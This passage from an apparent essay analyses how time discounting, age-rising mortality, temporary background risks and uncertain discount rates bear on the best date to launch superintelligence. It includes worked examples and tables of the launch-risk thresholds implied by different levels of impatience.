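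Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems, and he expects the same of AI. If he is right, r is close to zero during a pause, and waiting achieves little at any discount rate. The comparison is weaker for a first failure that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to fix the problem.

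### Why the loss is not constant

Even if delay shrinks the prize only through deaths, it doesn't shrink it by the same percentage every year, because death rates rise with age. Growiec and Prettner, who assume a constant death rate as Bostrom does, call this assumption "perpetual youth" and accept that it isn't fully realistic. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, 8 percent of the people now alive, or about 670 million, would still be living in a hundred years without superintelligence, far more than actually will be.

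The mistake can greatly change the best launch date. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 0.1 percent chance of dying each year, and that chance doubles every nine years. She can expect to live about 50 more years, which corresponds to a constant rate of 2 percent a year. If the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait under that constant rate is two and a half years, when the risk is about 15 percent. Using her actual chance of dying at each age, the best wait is 18 years, when the risk is 3 percent.

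For a fixed group of people, the yearly loss from delay stops after about 120 years, because none of them is left to benefit from a launch. By then other people will be alive, and decision-makers who take the person-affecting view will count them instead.

The danger from other catastrophes may also change. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the risk ended after three centuries, perhaps because people could detect every new disease and had spread beyond Earth, the chance would be 74 percent.

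When a danger is temporary, it can be best to wait much longer than its current level suggests. Suppose other catastrophes threaten humanity with extinction at 0.5 percent a year, the launch risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work reduces that risk by 1 percent a year. If the danger is permanent, the best choice is to launch after 41 years, with a 54 percent overall chance of success. If the planner knows that the danger will end in year 50, it is better to wait until then and continue safety work for a few more centuries, which raises the chance of success to more than 75 percent. A planner who wrongly assumed that the danger was permanent would launch nine years before it ended.

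In Gan's main scenario, the effect of a one-month pause also depends on when it happens and what people do during it, so no single yearly rate can describe it. A pause at the start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety research, raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12 percent in relative terms. The same pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. That limit becomes month 16.7 if the lab moves the computing power it had used for building stronger models into safety research, and month 14.8 if it uses all its computing power to serve customers.

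### When nobody knows the right rate

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that when the discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate matters most for valuing the distant future. Using the average of the plausible rates for that purpose is therefore a mistake.

Suppose the yearly danger of waiting is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent. The chance of surviving until year T is then

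½ × e^(−0.001T) + ½ × e^(−0.05T)

The second term soon becomes negligible. Surviving for 50 years would be strong evidence that the danger was low all along, and the probability that it is 5 percent would fall from one half to about 8 percent. The table shows the danger to expect in a given year if humanity has survived until then.

| Year | Expected danger, per year |
|---|---|
| Now | 2.55% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
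| 30 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.14% |

The economist Christian Gollier objected that an equally reasonable calculation gives the opposite result. Suppose the interest rate for the next century will be either 0.1 or 5 percent, with equal probability. The average present value of a dollar due in 100 years is 46 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 0.8 percent. But a dollar invested today will grow to an average of about $75, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3 percent. Over longer periods, the first rate falls toward 0.1 percent and the second rises toward 5 percent.

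Gollier and Weitzman later settled the puzzle in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?* (2010). They found that the two methods agree once people adjust their spending and saving to the interest rates they face. The long-run rate then declines towards its lowest possible value, as Weitzman had said.

The puzzle is about the return on money, so it doesn't arise when the cost of delay is a risk of dying. The chance of being alive at the launch is the average of the chances under each possible level of risk, and no second calculation gives a different answer.

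Declining discount rates matter less for the launch date than for policies such as storing nuclear waste, because most of the waits last only years or decades. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, a planner who used a constant discount rate of 2.55 percent would wait about 9 years. Accounting for uncertainty about the rate extends this to just over 11 years. The two possible rates, used separately, would give waits of 38 years and 4 years, so finding out which is right would matter far more than averaging them correctly.

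The method also works only for uncertainty about facts. Someone who can't decide between the person-affecting and impersonal views doesn't learn which is correct by surviving another 50 years.

### How impatient people really are

One could measure the discount rate that people use instead of arguing about what it should be. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2022 analysis by Matousek and colleagues that combines many experiments, in which people typically choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The average discount rate in these experiments is about 33 percent a year. Models of whole economies use rates of around 5 percent, which are meant to fit observed interest rates and levels of investment.

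Such a large gap suggests that the two numbers measure different things. The experimental estimates are very uncertain and vary with the setting. People discount health more heavily than money, and seem more patient in nature than in a city. Someone may also take money now because they need it this month, or because they doubt that the experimenter will pay up later. *Why wait?* notes that measured rates don't predict behaviour well outside the laboratory, and that the risk of dying explains only between a tenth and a hundredth of the impatience researchers observe in humans and animals. The death rate of 0.76 percent is within that range, at about a fortieth of 33 percent. The experiments are therefore very weak evidence of how much people want to avoid dying before a cure arrives.

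The 5 percent figure has a different problem, which is that interest rates reflect more than any pure time preference. They also reflect what people can earn by investing, how much richer they expect to become and how they feel about financial risk. A government that can earn 5 percent on its money has a good reason to compare other projects with that return. That reason doesn't apply to years of life, because nobody can invest a year of life now and get back more than a year later.

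Some economists argue that governments should use market rates anyway. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, examines four reasons for doing so and thinks that philosophers have rightly criticised three of them but missed the point of the fourth. A common democratic argument is that if citizens discount the future, their government should respect that. This has some force when the costs and benefits fall on the same citizens, but much less when people who can't vote yet would bear the cost. A person's choice between money today and money next year is also weak evidence of how much extinction risk they think others should face.

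Even if one of these measured rates were correct, it wouldn't determine the launch date. The next table shows the risk at which people now alive should launch, assuming today's death rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| Time preference, per year | Success only lengthens life | Life also twice as good | Life also ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 3% | 4.8% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
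| 5% | 4.2% | 19.8% | 32.2% |
| 33% | 1.6% | 38.9% | 68.7% |

How much better life becomes after a launch hardly affects the risk people should accept if they have no time preference. But if they discount the future at 33 percent a year, it can determine whether they should insist on a launch that is more than 98 percent safe or accept one that will probably kill everyone. Impatient people therefore need a good estimate of what life would be like soon after a launch, which is at least as hard to predict as the risk.

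### Putting off a launch for ever

The table uses constant rates, but people usually don't discount the future at a constant rate. Growiec and Prettner note that a hyperbolic curve, which is steep at first and then flattens, probably describes human discounting better. Bostrom's swimmer, who hesitates at the edge of the cold water, is an extreme case. A constant rate could explain his hesitation only if it were around 50 percent a minute, which would make tomorrow worthless to him.

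People who discount in this way can postpone something indefinitely while always meaning to do it soon. Suppose a launch does 10 units of immediate harm to the official who orders it, through fear and disruption, and each week of delay does 3 units of harm. The official gives full weight to this week and half weight to everything later. Launching now counts as 10 units and launching next week counts as half of 13, or 6.5, so the official waits. A week later the official faces the same choice. After ten weeks the delay has done 30 units of harm, three times as much as the launch would have, and the official still intends to launch next week.

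With a constant discount rate, the official would wait only if the rate were more than 23 percent a week. Very steep impatience about the near future can therefore cause endless delay, even though a high discount rate is supposed to express urgency.

A month in advance, both possible launch dates are in the future and get half weight, so the earlier one counts as a loss of 5 and the later one as a loss of 6.5. One remedy is therefore to have the official agree at that point, as they willingly would, to a rule that requires a launch once tests show the risk is below a fixed level. The rule would have to allow for late bad news, which an official looking for a reason to wait would be tempted to find.
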